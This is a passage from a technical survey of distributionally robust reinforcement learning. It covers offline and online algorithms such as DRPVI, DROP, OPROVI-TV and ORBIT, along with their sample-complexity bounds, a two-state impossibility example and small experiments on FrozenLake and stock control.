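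In the earlier example, let one factor always lead to the state worth 10 and the other to the state worth 6, with weights x and 1 − x. With a TV radius of 0.2, the adversary lowers the two expected values to 8 and 4.8, so the worst-case mean is 4.8 + 3.2x, which is linear in x. At x = 0.5 this is 6.4, compared with 6 for a TV ball around the whole row. The d-rectangular adversary is weaker because it cannot take all the probability it moves from the better factor. If d = SA and every state-action pair has its own feature, the model becomes an ordinary (s,a)-rectangular one.

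### Learning the factors

Ma and co-authors introduced this model to offline learning in 2022, using KL sets and a pessimistic algorithm for data with partial coverage. Liu and Xu report flaws in the proofs of that paper's main lemmas and theorems, and call its assumption about the KL dual variable ambiguous and perhaps unrealistically strong. Blanchet and colleagues also applied P2MPO to the model and proved bounds for TV and KL sets.

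Liu and Xu then proposed a practical algorithm for TV sets, called DRPVI. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024) independently proposed nearly the same algorithm, called DROP, in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*. Both algorithms work backwards from the last period, starting with V̂_{H+1} = 0.

1. For a given cap η, regress min(V̂_{h+1}(s'), η) on the features of the recorded pairs. The coefficient of feature i estimates the mean of min(V̂_{h+1}, η) under factor i.
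2. For each factor, search for the cap that maximizes this coefficient minus σ(η − min V̂_{h+1}). The maximum is the estimate of ν_{h,i}.
3. Compute the robust backup from these estimates and subtract the penalty b_h(s, a) = β Σ_i φ_i(s, a) √( (Λ_h^{−1})_{ii} ), where Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded pairs plus the identity matrix.
4. Limit the result to the possible range of values, choose the best action and continue with the previous period.

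The regression in step 1 separates the factors even though the data don't record which factor produced each transition. If there is a fail state, min V̂_{h+1} is known. Otherwise, Liu and Xu suggest finding it by numerical search.

Ordinary linear methods use the penalty √(φᵀΛ_h^{−1}φ), which measures the uncertainty of a single prediction. In the robust problem each factor has its own best cap, so the prediction combines coefficients from d different regressions, and DRPVI adds up their errors. This can make the penalty √d times larger. For example, if there are 100 factors and each occurs alone equally often in the data, the penalty is ten times larger at a state-action pair that mixes all the factors equally.

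The coefficient β is of order √d H. As with DRVI-LCB, pessimism limits the loss to the largest total penalty that π⋆ can accumulate under any kernel in the uncertainty set.

### Feature coverage and dimension

For DROP, Wang and colleagues define a clipped coverage coefficient for features. Let M_h be the average of φφᵀ under the data distribution in period h. If M_h is invertible, their definition amounts to

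C_f = d × max over h, i and P of min{ E^{⋆,P}[φ_i²], 1/d } × (M_h^{−1})_{ii},

where P ranges over the uncertainty set and E^{⋆,P} is the average over the visits of π⋆ under P. The last factor is large if the data contain little information about factor i. Factors that π⋆ never uses do not count.

The stronger condition of full feature coverage requires the smallest eigenvalue κ of every M_h to be positive, and κ is at most 1/d. The table compares how many episodes the bounds require for TV sets. C_1 is the unclipped counterpart of C_f/d, and C_f is at most dC_1.

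| Method | Coverage | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| P2MPO | Factors used by π⋆ | C_1d⁴H⁴/ε² |
| DROP | Factors used by π⋆ | C_f d²H⁴/ε² |
| DROP and DRPVI | All factors | dH⁴/(κε²) |
| VA-DRPVI, with variance weights | All factors | dH² min{1/σ, H}²/(κε²) |

DROP thus improves on P2MPO by a factor of at least d. But its bound can grow faster than d², because C_f can grow with d. For example, if every factor occurs alone and equally often, both in the data and along the path of π⋆, then C_1 = 1 and C_f = d. DROP's partial-coverage bound is then d³H⁴/ε², while the full-coverage bound for the same data is d²H⁴/ε².

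DROP's bounds also hold only if the number of episodes exceeds about 1/d_min, where d_min is the smallest positive probability of any state-action pair in the data. This threshold can be very large in a large state space, and with continuous states there may be no positive minimum. The condition can therefore bring back the dependence on the number of states that features were supposed to remove. Liu and Xu's minimum number of episodes depends on d, H and κ instead, but their result requires full coverage.

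### Variance weighting and the lower bound

VA-DRPVI, Liu and Xu's second algorithm, gives more weight to transitions whose next value varies little, because they provide more precise information. It estimates the variances from a separate part of the data. The weighting helps most when robustness narrows the range of values, as in the simulator results for TV sets. With a radius of σ at every factor, the range is at most (1 − (1 − σ)^H)/σ, which never exceeds 1/σ or H. At H = 100 and σ = 0.1, the algorithm's bound falls by a factor of 100.

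The improvement applies only to very large datasets, because VA-DRPVI's guarantee holds only with at least about d²H⁶/κ episodes. With d = 10, κ = 0.1 and the same H and σ, that is 10¹⁵ episodes. DRPVI needs about 10¹⁰/ε² episodes in this case, so the variance-weighted bound is better only for ε below about 0.003. Wang and colleagues prove a similar improvement for a variance-weighted version of DROP, but only for √d ≥ H, which means at least 10,000 features for 100 periods.

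Liu and Xu also proved the first lower bound for offline learning in these models. For σ up to 3/4 and more than about d⁶ episodes, there are problems on which every algorithm loses at least a constant times

max over P of Σ_h E^{⋆,P}[ Σ_i φ_i √( (Σ_h^{−1})_{ii} ) ],

where the matrix Σ_h is the variance-weighted version of Λ_h. The loss bound for VA-DRPVI is the same expression multiplied by about √d. Liu and Xu call the algorithm minimax optimal, but this gap still corresponds to a factor of d in the number of episodes. The lower bound does show that two features of the upper bound are unavoidable: the sum over separate factors and the maximum over kernels. Good coverage under the nominal kernel is not enough in general.

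Full feature coverage also excludes environments with states that can never occur in the nominal environment. Liu and Xu conjecture that a policy learned from nominal data could be arbitrarily bad if such states appear after deployment. A fail state is an exception, because its value is known in advance.

### Can the learner do without closure?

For ordinary offline learning there is an alternative to closure, which *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) analyses under the name *weight realizability*. The learner has a class F that contains the best Q-function and a class W of weights, each at most B. One weight in W must equal the ratio between the visit frequencies of the best policy and those of the data. The learner keeps every f in F for which the average of

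w(s, a) [ f(s, a) − r − f(s') ]

over the n records is within B H √(2 log(|F||W|/δ)/n) of zero for every w in W, where f(s') is the value of the best action in s'. With high probability, the true Q-function survives this test, and every surviving function has a small average Bellman error along the path of the best policy. The test averages signed errors, so random variation in the next state cancels out. It doesn't fit one function to the backup of another, so F need not be closed.

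A robust version would be harder to construct. The learner would also need a class of caps, as in RFQI, because an average over single next states does not give the robust backup. The visit ratio would have to describe π⋆ under a worst kernel, which depends on the unknown robust value function. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* states that guarantees for ordinary learning do not transfer directly to the robust problem. At the end of 2025, it still described the theory of robust learning with function approximation as mainly limited to the linear case.

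## 2021 to 2024: learning by interaction, and why it can fail

A learner with a fixed dataset needs that dataset to cover the right states, whereas a learner that interacts with the training environment can collect more data wherever it has too little. In an ordinary MDP this is enough, and the best algorithms need about H³SA/ε² episodes for any transition kernel. In a robust MDP interaction can fail completely, because a policy's robust value may depend on states that the learner never reaches in the training environment.

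### Learning from a policy that already explores

The earliest online methods do not address exploration. They learn from one long stream of transitions and assume that the policy generating it visits every state and action often enough.

Most of them build on Q-learning, which stores a table of values Q(s, a) and no kernel. After each transition from s to s', it moves the entry for the visited pair a small step α towards the target r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a'). Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, adapted this to R-contamination sets, whose adversary can replace a fraction σ of the nominal distribution. It always puts that fraction on the worst state, so with V(s) = max_a Q(s, a) the update becomes

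Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ(1 − σ) V(s') + γσ min V ].

The target for the contamination set is linear in the nominal kernel, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the robust backup. The same target is too high for a total variation (TV) ball of the same radius. The TV ball contains the contamination set, and its adversary is stronger because it can take probability from only the good outcomes, while the contamination adversary has to take it from good and bad outcomes alike.

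The guarantee uses two properties of the stream. Let μ_min be the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair, and let t_mix be the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the stream forgets where it started. Every entry of the table is then within ε of its true robust value after about

1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ))

transitions, which equalled the bound then known for ordinary Q-learning. An earlier robust version by Roy and co-authors had used an uncertainty set that was not centred on the nominal kernel, and it converged only under a strict condition on the discount factor. Wang and Zou need no such condition. They trained on FrozenLake and Cartpole, with some transitions replaced by jumps to random states, and tested without the jumps. Robust Q-learning earned much more than ordinary Q-learning. That is a test of one kind of change only, from a noisy training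 environment to a clean one.

*Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) handles TV sets by altering the sample. When the observed next state has a value above a threshold, the algorithm may replace it with a fixed bad state, so that the altered samples follow the worst kernel. In the earlier example with next values 10, 6 and 0, nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and σ = 0.2, the algorithm replaces the best state with the worst in two of every seven visits to the best state. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the targets average 6.2, which is the worst-case value. The right threshold changes as the value estimates change, so the algorithm computes it from the value function of an earlier stage. The algorithm needs memory proportional to SA, whereas storing a kernel takes S²A.

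Their bound, in the revision of October 2026, is

1/(μ_min(1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, σ}ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ)).

At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the main term of the sample count is 10⁷/(μ_min ε²), a tenth of what ordinary Q-learning needs. If the stream visits all state-action pairs equally often, μ_min is 1/(SA), and the count is 100 times the best possible with a simulator. This extra factor, 1/(1 − γ), is unavoidable for ordinary Q-learning, and Jiao and Li think it is also unavoidable in the robust case. The previous bound for a single stream, proved for χ² sets, grew as the ninth power of 1/μ_min.

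*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2020) handles large state spaces by representing the value function as a weighted sum of features. Its algorithm follows the current policy, fits the weights of that policy's robust value by least squares, switches to the actions that look best under the fitted values, and repeats. The uncertainty set is formed by adding a ball of perturbations to the nominal kernel. Because that kernel is unknown, the ball used by the algorithm may include perturbations that make some probabilities negative.

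The theorem bounds the limiting error of the policies in terms of how well the features can represent robust values, but it gives no sample complexity. It also requires strong conditions. For some β, γ times any transition probability the adversary can produce must be at most β times the nominal probability of the same transition under an exploring policy. Summing over next states shows that β is at least γ. The convergence proof requires β below 1/2, so the guarantee covers only discount factors below 1/2, an effective horizon of less than two periods. Panaganti and Kalathil report that the algorithm also converged in experiments that violated the condition. On three standard control tasks with altered physics, it did about as well as a robust method that used deep networks.

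| Method | Uncertainty set | What the data must satisfy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zou | R-contamination | One policy visits every pair | 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁵ε²), plus mixing term |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | Ball of perturbations | Every policy explores; no transition much likelier than under P0 | Error in the limit |
| Jiao and Li | TV | One policy visits every pair | 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, σ}ε²), plus mixing term |

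The strength of these conditions depends on μ_min. If the nominal kernel never reaches some state, μ_min is zero and the bounds in the table are infinite. Even if every state can be reached, acting at random can take very long. In a corridor of 20 steps, where one of two actions leads forward and the other leads back to the start, a random policy reaches the far end about once in two million steps. A learner that records which actions failed gets there in a few hundred. For ordinary MDPs, algorithms that explore deliberately have bounds that do not contain μ_min. It was not yet clear whether the same was possible for robust learning.

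### Two states and three periods

Lu and colleagues proved that robust learning by interaction is impossible in general. Their example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per period, and a bad state, which gives 0. An episode starts in the good state and lasts three periods. Under the nominal kernel, the process never leaves the good state. If it were in the bad state in period 2, one of two actions would lead back to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q, but the learner does not know in advance which action is which.

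The adversary has a TV ball of radius σ, with σ at most q. It moves the process from good to bad with probability σ, and it lowers the chance of recovery by the same amount. Working backwards gives the robust values:

- In period 3, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0.
- In period 2, the good state is worth 1 + (1 − σ) = 2 − σ. The bad state is worth p − σ with the right action and q − σ with the wrong one.
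- In period 1, the good state is worth 1 + (1 − σ)(2 − σ) + σ × (value of the bad state in period 2).

Choosing the wrong action in the bad state therefore lowers the robust value of the start by σ(p − q). For p = 0.9, q = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, that value is 2.58 with the right action and 2.44 with the wrong one.

The learner sees the good state three times in every episode and collects a reward of 3, whatever it does and whichever action is the right one. Its plan for the bad state cannot depend on the answer. If it plans the first action with probability x, it is wrong with probability 1 − x in one version of the problem and x in the other. These add up to 1, so in at least one version its expected regret after K episodes is at least

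σ(p − q)K/2.

With the numbers above this is 0.07 per episode, and it is as large in the millionth episode as in the first.

The dependence on H comes from chaining together H/3 copies of the example. At the start of each copy, the bad state gives a reward of 1 and leads to the good state, so reaching the bad state in one copy does not affect the next. The losses add up to at least σ(p − q)HK/6. Every algorithm therefore has regret of order σHK on at least one such problem, and by the same argument, for small enough ε, no number of episodes brings it within ε of the best robust value.

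An ordinary learner does not have this difficulty, because a state it can never reach adds nothing to its value. A robust learner with a simulator avoids it too, because it can sample transitions from the bad state directly. In this example, ten draws of either action show which action is better with probability above 99%. A fixed dataset that includes the bad state also works, but no policy starting in the good state could have collected such data under the nominal kernel. The assumption of good coverage therefore supplies information here that interaction cannot.

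Lu and colleagues point out that the result still holds if the bad state is reachable but the nominal kernel leaves the good state with probability only 2^(−H). At H = 50, the learner would wait about 10¹⁵ periods for one visit. In 2022, Dong and co-authors had announced an algorithm with regret of order √K for TV sets, provided that every state has positive probability after every action. Lu and colleagues report that the proof misuses one of its lemmas, which invalidates the bound. Their modified example also shows that positive probabilities alone cannot guarantee a bound polynomial in H.

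### What the learner is missing

The difficulty is support shift, as a single backup shows. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with nominal probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and σ = 0.2.

| Adversary | Worst probabilities | Worst mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 9.2 |
| Restricted TV set, no unseen states | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 8.4 |
| Full TV ball | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.2 |

If the unseen state had a value m between 0 and 6, the worst mean over the full ball would be 7.2 + 0.2m. The TV dual formula likewise depends on an average under the nominal kernel and the lowest value of any state. The learner can estimate the average through interaction, but may never learn the lowest value that way.

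Knowing that lowest value would still not be enough. In the two-state example, a learner told that the bad state is worth 0.7 under the best action would still not know which action that is. If the worst state were worth nothing under every policy, though, it would not matter how the learner acted there.

Lu and colleagues assume exactly this. Their *vanishing minimal value* condition requires that min_s V^{⋆,σ}(s) = 0 in the first period, and that the episode does not start in a state that attains the minimum. Since rewards are never negative, a state whose best robust value is zero has a robust value of zero under every policy. The adversary can also keep the process among such states, so every later period has a state with value zero too. The two-state example violates the condition because the bad state has value p − σ in period 2.

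The fail states of offline learning satisfy the new condition, since they give no reward and the process never leaves them under the nominal kernel, but the condition is more general. Suppose there are two states, only the second gives a reward, and the nominal kernel moves the process from the first to the second with probability σ. The first state is not a fail state, because the process can leave it. But its robust value in a two-period episode is zero, because a TV adversary with radius σ can reduce the probability of leaving to zero.

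### An adversary that cannot invent transitions

The condition turns the full TV ball into something more harmless. For any function V with a minimum of zero,

min over the TV ball of E[V] = (1 − σ) × min { Σ p(s') V(s') : p(s') ≤ P0(s' | s, a)/(1 − σ) }.

This follows from the CVaR form of the TV backup, (1 − σ) CVaR_{1−σ} + σ min V, when the last term is zero. In the table's example, the adversary on the right-hand side can multiply each probability by at most 1.25. It assigns probability 0.25 to the middle state and 0.75 to the best state. The mean is then 9, and 0.8 × 9 is again 7.2.

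The formula can be read as describing a process that ends in each period with probability σ and then yields no further reward. If the process continues, the adversary can make nominal transitions somewhat more likely but cannot create new ones. Over h periods the adversary can multiply the probability of a path by at most 1/(1 − σ)^h, but the process survives that long with probability (1 − σ)^h. These factors cancel, so no state weighs more in the robust value than its frequency of visits under the nominal kernel. A learner that explores well under that kernel therefore visits every state in proportion to its importance.

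The equivalence also works in the other direction. If a problem has a bounded-ratio set, the learner can add an imaginary fail state, rescale the rewards and treat the problem as one with a TV ball. Lu and colleagues use this method to obtain a regret bound for discounted finite-horizon problems, provided the discount factor γ is at most 1 − σ. This condition allows little robustness when γ is high. At γ = 0.99, the adversary can raise a probability by at most about 1% of its nominal value.

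### OPROVI-TV

Their algorithm, Optimistic Robust Value Iteration for TV Robust Set (OPROVI-TV), explores by *optimism*. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of poorly known actions, whereas an offline learner subtracts a penalty. The bonus leads the learner to try these actions, and either an action is as good as estimated or the new data lower its estimate.

Each episode goes through these steps.

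1. Estimate the nominal kernel by the observed frequencies P̂_h(s' | s, a), or by a uniform distribution for pairs never tried.
2. Set V^up and V^low to zero after the last period and work backwards. For V = V^up and V = V^low, compute the worst mean w(V) = max over η between 0 and H of { (1 − σ)η − E[(η − V(s'))_+] }, with the expectation under P̂_h.
3. Set Q^up = min{ r + w(V^up) + b, min{H, 1/σ} } and Q^low = max{ r + w(V^low) − b, 0 }, where b is the bonus.
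4. In each state choose the action with the highest Q^up, and let V^up and V^low be the two estimates for that action.
5. Play this policy for one episode and add the H transitions to the data.

After K episodes, the algorithm returns one of its K policies at random. Step 2 uses the TV dual formula with zero in place of the lowest value. The upper limit in step 3 is the range bound for TV values, which also bounds the values themselves when the smallest is zero.

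For a pair with N earlier observations, and with c₁ and c₂ standing for constants and logarithms, the bonus is

b = √(c₁ Var[(V^up + V^low)/2] / N) + (2/H) E[V^up − V^low] + c₂H²S/N + 1/√K,

where Var and E refer to the next state under P̂_h. The first term is a multiple of the standard error of the mean next value. That standard error ought to use the true robust value function, which the learner does not know, so the algorithm uses the midpoint of its two estimates and pays for the difference with the second term. The third term covers errors that shrink faster. The last covers the search over η, since the proof checks only a fine grid of caps.

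### Why the regret grows only as √K

With high probability, the true robust value of the policy played and the best robust value both lie between V^low and V^up. The regret is then at most the sum over episodes of V^up − V^low at the starting state. The remaining step is to show that this gap closes.

For any cap η, replacing V^low with V^up raises the expression in step 2 by at most the average of V^up − V^low. The gap between the two backups at a pair (s, a) is therefore at most the average gap at the next state under the nominal kernel, plus a few times the bonus. Without the zero minimum, the dual formula would add a term of up to σ times the difference between the lowest V^up and the lowest V^low. In the two-state example, that difference is the gap at the bad state, which would never shrink because the learner never visits that state.

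The gaps thus add up along the states that the learner actually visits. Three facts turn this into a number:

- The sum of 1/N over all visits is about HSA, because each of the HSA combinations of period, state and action contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows only logarithmically.
- The variances of the next robust value, summed over an episode, come to at most about H min{H, 1/σ}, instead of the H min{H, 1/σ}² that one would get by bounding each period separately.
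- By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of √(Var/N) is at most the square root of the product of the two sums.

The regret after K episodes is therefore of order

√( min{H, 1/σ} H²SAK ),

and the number of episodes needed for an ε-optimal policy is about

min{H, 1/σ} H²SA/ε².

At σ = 0 the bound is H³SA/ε², the best possible rate for ordinary online learning. The condition on the minimal value rules nothing out in that case, because one can always add a fail state that the process never enters. At H = 100 and σ = 0.1, the bound is a tenth of its value at σ = 0.

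Lu and colleagues note that the formula matches the optimal simulator bound of Shi and colleagues, with H in place of the effective horizon. However, the simulator bound is measured in single transitions, while the formula is measured in episodes of H transitions each, so the online learner needs H times as many transitions. This extra factor is natural because the kernel may change from period to period, which gives the learner H times as many rows to estimate.

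The formula also describes only the leading term. The proof includes another regret term, of order H³S²A, which does not grow with K. With 100 states, 10 actions, H = 100 and σ = 0.1, reaching ε = 1 requires 10⁸ episodes according to the leading term but 10¹¹ according to this one. The leading term is the larger of the two only for ε below about 0.001. Lu and colleagues state the bound for all ε up to a constant times min{1, 1/(σH)}, a range that seems too large by a factor of S. The constants are also large, because the gap can grow by a factor of 1 + 12/H per period, which compounds to e¹², or about 160,000, over a long episode.

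### Stock control with a point of no return

Lu and colleagues use the shop with a backlog of unfilled orders as an application. Stock ranges from −B to I, and the shop can order up to Q units per period. If the backlog exceeds B, the shop enters a fail state, in which it pays the maximum cost in every remaining period. The reward in that state is zero, so the condition holds by construction.

The shift concerns demand: its distribution may move by up to σ in TV. Different levels of demand can lead to the same stock, and merging outcomes never increases the TV distance. The resulting transition probabilities therefore lie within σ of the nominal ones, and the learner can work with a TV ball around the transitions. OPROVI-TV needs about

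min{H, 1/σ} H²(I + B)Q/ε²

episodes, however many levels of demand there are. For I = 20, B = 10, Q = 20, H = 50 and σ = 0.1, that is 1.5 × 10⁷/ε² episodes of 50 periods. No shop could collect so much experience, so the training environment has to be a computer model. In most such models one can set the stock to any level and observe what follows, which makes them generative models and removes the need to explore. The analysis also lets the distribution of demand depend on the stock and the order. If customers don't know what is on the shelf, every sale is informative about every row of the kernel, and far fewer observations should be enough.

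A less obvious drawback of the larger ball is that it contains transitions that no demand could cause. Even if the shop has 20 units in stock and never gets more than five customers, the adversary can send it straight into the fail state with probability σ. Lu and colleagues call the ball conservative, and it does lower the robust value of every policy, but it can also make the decisions bolder.

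The last period of the original two-unit shop shows how. If only demand can shift, the order of one becomes the better one at a radius of 0.1. Now add a disaster that the adversary can bring about after any order, with a payoff f of at most 2. It moves probability σ from the best outcome to the disaster, so the two orders are worth

- 12(0.5 − σ) + 2 × 0.5 + σf for an order of two,
- 6(1 − σ) + σf for an order of one.

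These are equal at σ = 1/6. For radii between 0.1 and 0.167, the planner with the larger uncertainty set orders more. The adversary uses up its budget on a disaster that no order can prevent, so the planner no longer guards against weak demand by ordering less.

### How restrictive the condition is

The vanishing minimal value condition describes some tasks reasonably well, such as the one with the robot that cannot get up after a fall. It also suits tasks that give a reward only when the agent reaches a goal, if there is at least one state from which the adversary can stop the agent from reaching it.

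Elsewhere, assuming the condition is a modelling decision. A shop with an unusually long backlog can recover when the next delivery arrives, so a policy still has some value in that situation. Shifting the rewards so that the smallest is zero does not help, because the condition concerns the total reward over the whole episode. The two-state example already has a smallest reward of zero and still fails. Data from the training environment cannot confirm the condition, because they lack the relevant states.

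A planner can always impose the condition by adding a fail state to the model. This makes any problem learnable, but it also changes the problem. In the two-state example with σ = 0.2, the adversary would send the process to the fail state instead of the bad state. The robust value of the start would drop to 2.44 whatever the learner planned for the bad state, so the learner's regret in the new problem would be zero. Under the original uncertainty set, its plan would still be no better than a guess.

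Lu and colleagues also extend OPROVI-TV to robust Markov games. KL and χ² sets exclude unreachable states without any condition on values, but later bounds for these sets include a supremal visitation ratio, which measures how much more often the adversary can make rare states occur.

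## 2025 to 2026: interaction under other uncertainty sets

KL and χ² adversaries cannot create new transitions, so the two-state example in which every online learner fails under TV does not apply to them. An online learner can, in principle, visit every state that matters, but this may take a very long time because a state that is rare in training can become common under these adversaries.

The vanishing minimal value condition, which makes TV sets learnable, does not prevent this. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu et al., 2025) proves that if there are fail states, the worst-case TV kernel never makes any non-fail state more likely than it is under P0. If it did, the adversary could move the excess probability to a fail state instead, which would lower the value without increasing the TV distance.

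Under KL and χ², each further increase in a single state's probability adds more to the divergence than the last, so the adversary spreads the added probability over several bad states, including states where the learner's choices matter. In the earlier example with next-state values 10, 6 and 0, the KL and χ² adversaries raised the probability of the middle state from 0.20 to 0.24, while the TV adversary left it unchanged. If the nominal kernel gives a fail state zero probability from some state, the KL and χ² adversaries cannot assign it any probability there.

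### The supremal visitation ratio

He and colleagues measure the difficulty by comparing how often a policy visits each state under two kernels. Let P^π be the kernel in the uncertainty set that is worst for policy π, and let d_h^{π,P}(s) be the probability that π is in state s in period h under kernel P. The *supremal visitation ratio* is

C_vr = max over π, h and s of d_h^{π,P^π}(s) / d_h^{π,P0}(s).

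Without robustness, the two kernels are the same and C_vr is 1. The offline coverage coefficients compare the best robust policy's visits with a dataset someone else collected. Here every policy collects its own data, so C_vr compares each policy's visits under the two kernels, but it takes the maximum over all policies.

Suppose an episode starts in the first state of a three-state chain, then moves to a critical state with nominal probability 0.01 or to an ordinary state with probability 0.99. The adversary can raise the critical state's probability to 0.2 with a KL radius of 0.43 or a χ² radius of 3.65.

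| State | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Critical | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The largest ratio is 20, so C_vr = 20.

Suppose that two actions in the critical state differ in value by Δ. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² visits, or 100/Δ² episodes, so after K episodes the learner still confuses actions that differ by about 10/√K. Choosing the worse action loses 0.2Δ of robust value per episode, for a total regret of about 2√K. An ordinary learner would lose only 0.01Δ per episode, or 0.1√K in total.

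For a state with nominal probability d and worst-case probability u, the same calculation gives a regret of about √(u × (u/d) × K). If u is not small, this grows like √(C_vr K).

### ORBIT

The algorithm of He and colleagues, Online Robust Bellman Iteration (ORBIT), is simpler than OPROVI-TV because it keeps only an upper estimate of the values. Otherwise each episode follows the same steps. Working backwards from V̂_{H+1} = 0, the learner sets

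Q̂_h(s, a) = min{ r̂_h(s, a) + w_h(s, a) + b_h(s, a), H − h + 1 },

where r̂_h(s, a) is the average reward observed so far and w_h(s, a) is the worst mean of V̂_{h+1} in the ball around the estimated row. It plays the action with the highest Q̂_h(s, a), and V̂_h(s) is that highest value.

The bonus b shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the pair has been observed before. The table omits constants and logarithms. As before, p_min is the smallest positive nominal transition probability.

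| Set | Bonus multiplied by √n | Leading term of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| TV | HS | H²√(C_vr S³AK) |
| χ² | (1 + √σ)HS | (1 + √σ)H²√(C_vr S³AK) |
| KL | 1 + H√S/(σp_min) | (1 + H√S/(σp_min)) H√(C_vr SAK) |

The learner does not need to know C_vr, because no bonus contains it. For KL sets it does need a lower limit on p_min.

The proof starts from optimism. With high probability V̂ is at least the best robust value, so the regret of an episode is at most V̂ minus the robust value of the policy played. Following that policy under its own worst kernel bounds this difference by twice the sum of the bonuses along the way. The trouble is that the counts n grow with visits under the nominal kernel, while the bonuses are averaged over visits under the worst one. Writing d and u for the two visit probabilities of a state-action pair, and summing over all pairs, periods and episodes, the Cauchy-Schwarz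 inequality and u ≤ C_vr d give

Σ u/√n ≤ √(Σ u) √(Σ u/n) ≤ √(HK) √(C_vr Σ d/n).

As in the proof for OPROVI-TV, Σ d/n is about HSA, so the right-hand side is about H√(C_vr SAK). Multiplying this by the size of the bonus gives the entries in the table.

A second term, of order C_vr S²AH² for TV and χ² sets, does not grow with K. It exceeds the first term until K reaches about C_vr SA.

The TV row is consistent with the impossibility result of Lu and colleagues. In their example the bad state has nominal probability zero and positive worst-case probability, so C_vr is infinite. C_vr is also infinite if the only unreachable state is a fail state, although OPROVI-TV can learn such problems. A finite C_vr is therefore sufficient for learning but not necessary, since C_vr covers every state, including those where mistakes do not reduce the return.

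### What the lower bound confirms

He and colleagues prove that for each of the three sets, every algorithm has regret of order at least √(C_vr K) on some problem. This lower bound matches the upper bounds in C_vr and K, but it does not include S, A, H or the KL factors 1/σ and 1/p_min.

At least some of this gap is due to loose upper bounds. With σ = 0 and C_vr = 1, ORBIT's bound for TV sets is about S³AH⁴/ε² episodes, compared with H³SA/ε² for the best ordinary algorithms. With 100 states and 100 periods, ORBIT's bound is a million times larger. One factor of S looks easy to remove. The proof bounds the total error of an estimated row, which already covers every possible value function, but then adds another factor of √S to the bonus for the same purpose.

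He and colleagues also construct problems with C_vr = 2^(2A), on which every algorithm has regret of order 2^A √K. With ten actions, C_vr is about a million and the regret is about 1,000√K. The critical state has an exponentially small probability under the nominal kernel but a constant probability under the worst kernel. A learner incurs a constant loss per episode until it has played enough episodes to explore that state.

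### Three experiments

The first test isolates the ratio, using a problem with three periods, six states, ten actions and a TV radius of 1/3. From the initial state, the process moves to a critical state with nominal probability x. In that state, one action leads to a reward of 1 with probability 5/6, and the other nine do so with probability 1/2. If the process does not reach the critical state, the reward is 1/2 for certain. He and colleagues restrict the adversary to transitions that exist in the nominal model and calculate C_vr = 3 + 1/x.

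ORBIT was trained for 1,000 episodes at different values of x, and the resulting policies were tested under the worst kernel. The reward fell further below the optimum of 1/2 as the ratio rose. This is expected given how few times the learner visits the critical state. At x = 0.01, where the ratio is 103, it visits that state about ten times, once for each action. A wrong choice there lowers the robust value by about 0.11.

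The second test used a problem with three periods, five states and five actions, and training again lasted 1,000 episodes. The test environment then diverted a share of the first-period transitions from a state with reward 1 to a state with reward 0. The non-robust policy's reward dropped steeply as this share grew, and every robust policy outperformed it once the share exceeded 0.6.

The third was FrozenLake, with 25 periods per episode and 1,000 training episodes. In training, the agent moved in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise slipped sideways. In the tests, the environment reversed its chosen action with a probability of up to 0.3. After the radius and the bonus were tuned, the robust policies beat the non-robust ones in most cases.

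These experiments test the robust backup more than the exploration rule, because they replaced the theoretical bonus with a tuned constant divided by √K. The theoretical bonus would have been useless here because it would have kept every estimate at its upper limit throughout training. For the TV set on a 16-state map, with a 5% probability of error, the bonus is still about 196 after 1,000 visits to a state-action pair, although no value can exceed 25.

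### A price instead of a limit

He and colleagues also apply ORBIT to *penalty-based* robust MDPs, often called regularized robust MDPs. The adversary may choose any kernel, but it pays β for each unit of divergence from the nominal one. The value of a policy becomes

V^{π,β}(s) = min over all P of E^{π,P}[ Σ_h ( r_h + β D(P_h(· | s_h, a_h), P0_h(· | s_h, a_h)) ) ],

starting from s_1 = s. A small β means a strong adversary, and as β grows the problem approaches an ordinary MDP. Earlier work had studied this model with simulators and with fixed data.

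For KL penalties, the backup has a closed form. The dual formula for hard KL sets was derived by minimizing Σ p(s') v(s') + λ[KL(p‖q) − σ] over p for a fixed multiplier λ, where q is the nominal distribution of the next state and v its value. Setting λ = β and dropping the constant −λσ gives the penalized problem. The worst distribution is therefore again proportional to q(s') exp(−v(s')/β), and the backup is −β log E[exp(−v/β)], with the mean taken under q.

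In the earlier example with values 10, 6 and 0, the optimal Lagrange multiplier for a radius of 0.1 was about 8.5. At β = 8.5, the penalized adversary chooses the same distribution, with a mean of 6.63. Adding the penalty of 8.5 × 0.1 = 0.85 gives a backup of 7.48. The two models still generally lead to different policies, because the optimal multiplier for a hard set varies across state-action pairs, whereas β is the same everywhere.

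| Penalty | Backup | Leading term of ORBIT's regret |
|---|---|---|
| TV | E[min(v, min v + β)] | H²S√(C_vr AK) |
| KL | −β log E[exp(−v/β)] | (1 + βe^(H/β)√S) H√(C_vr SAK) |
| χ² | max over η of { E[min(v, η)] − Var[min(v, η)]/(4β) } | (1 + H/β)H²√(C_vr S³AK) |

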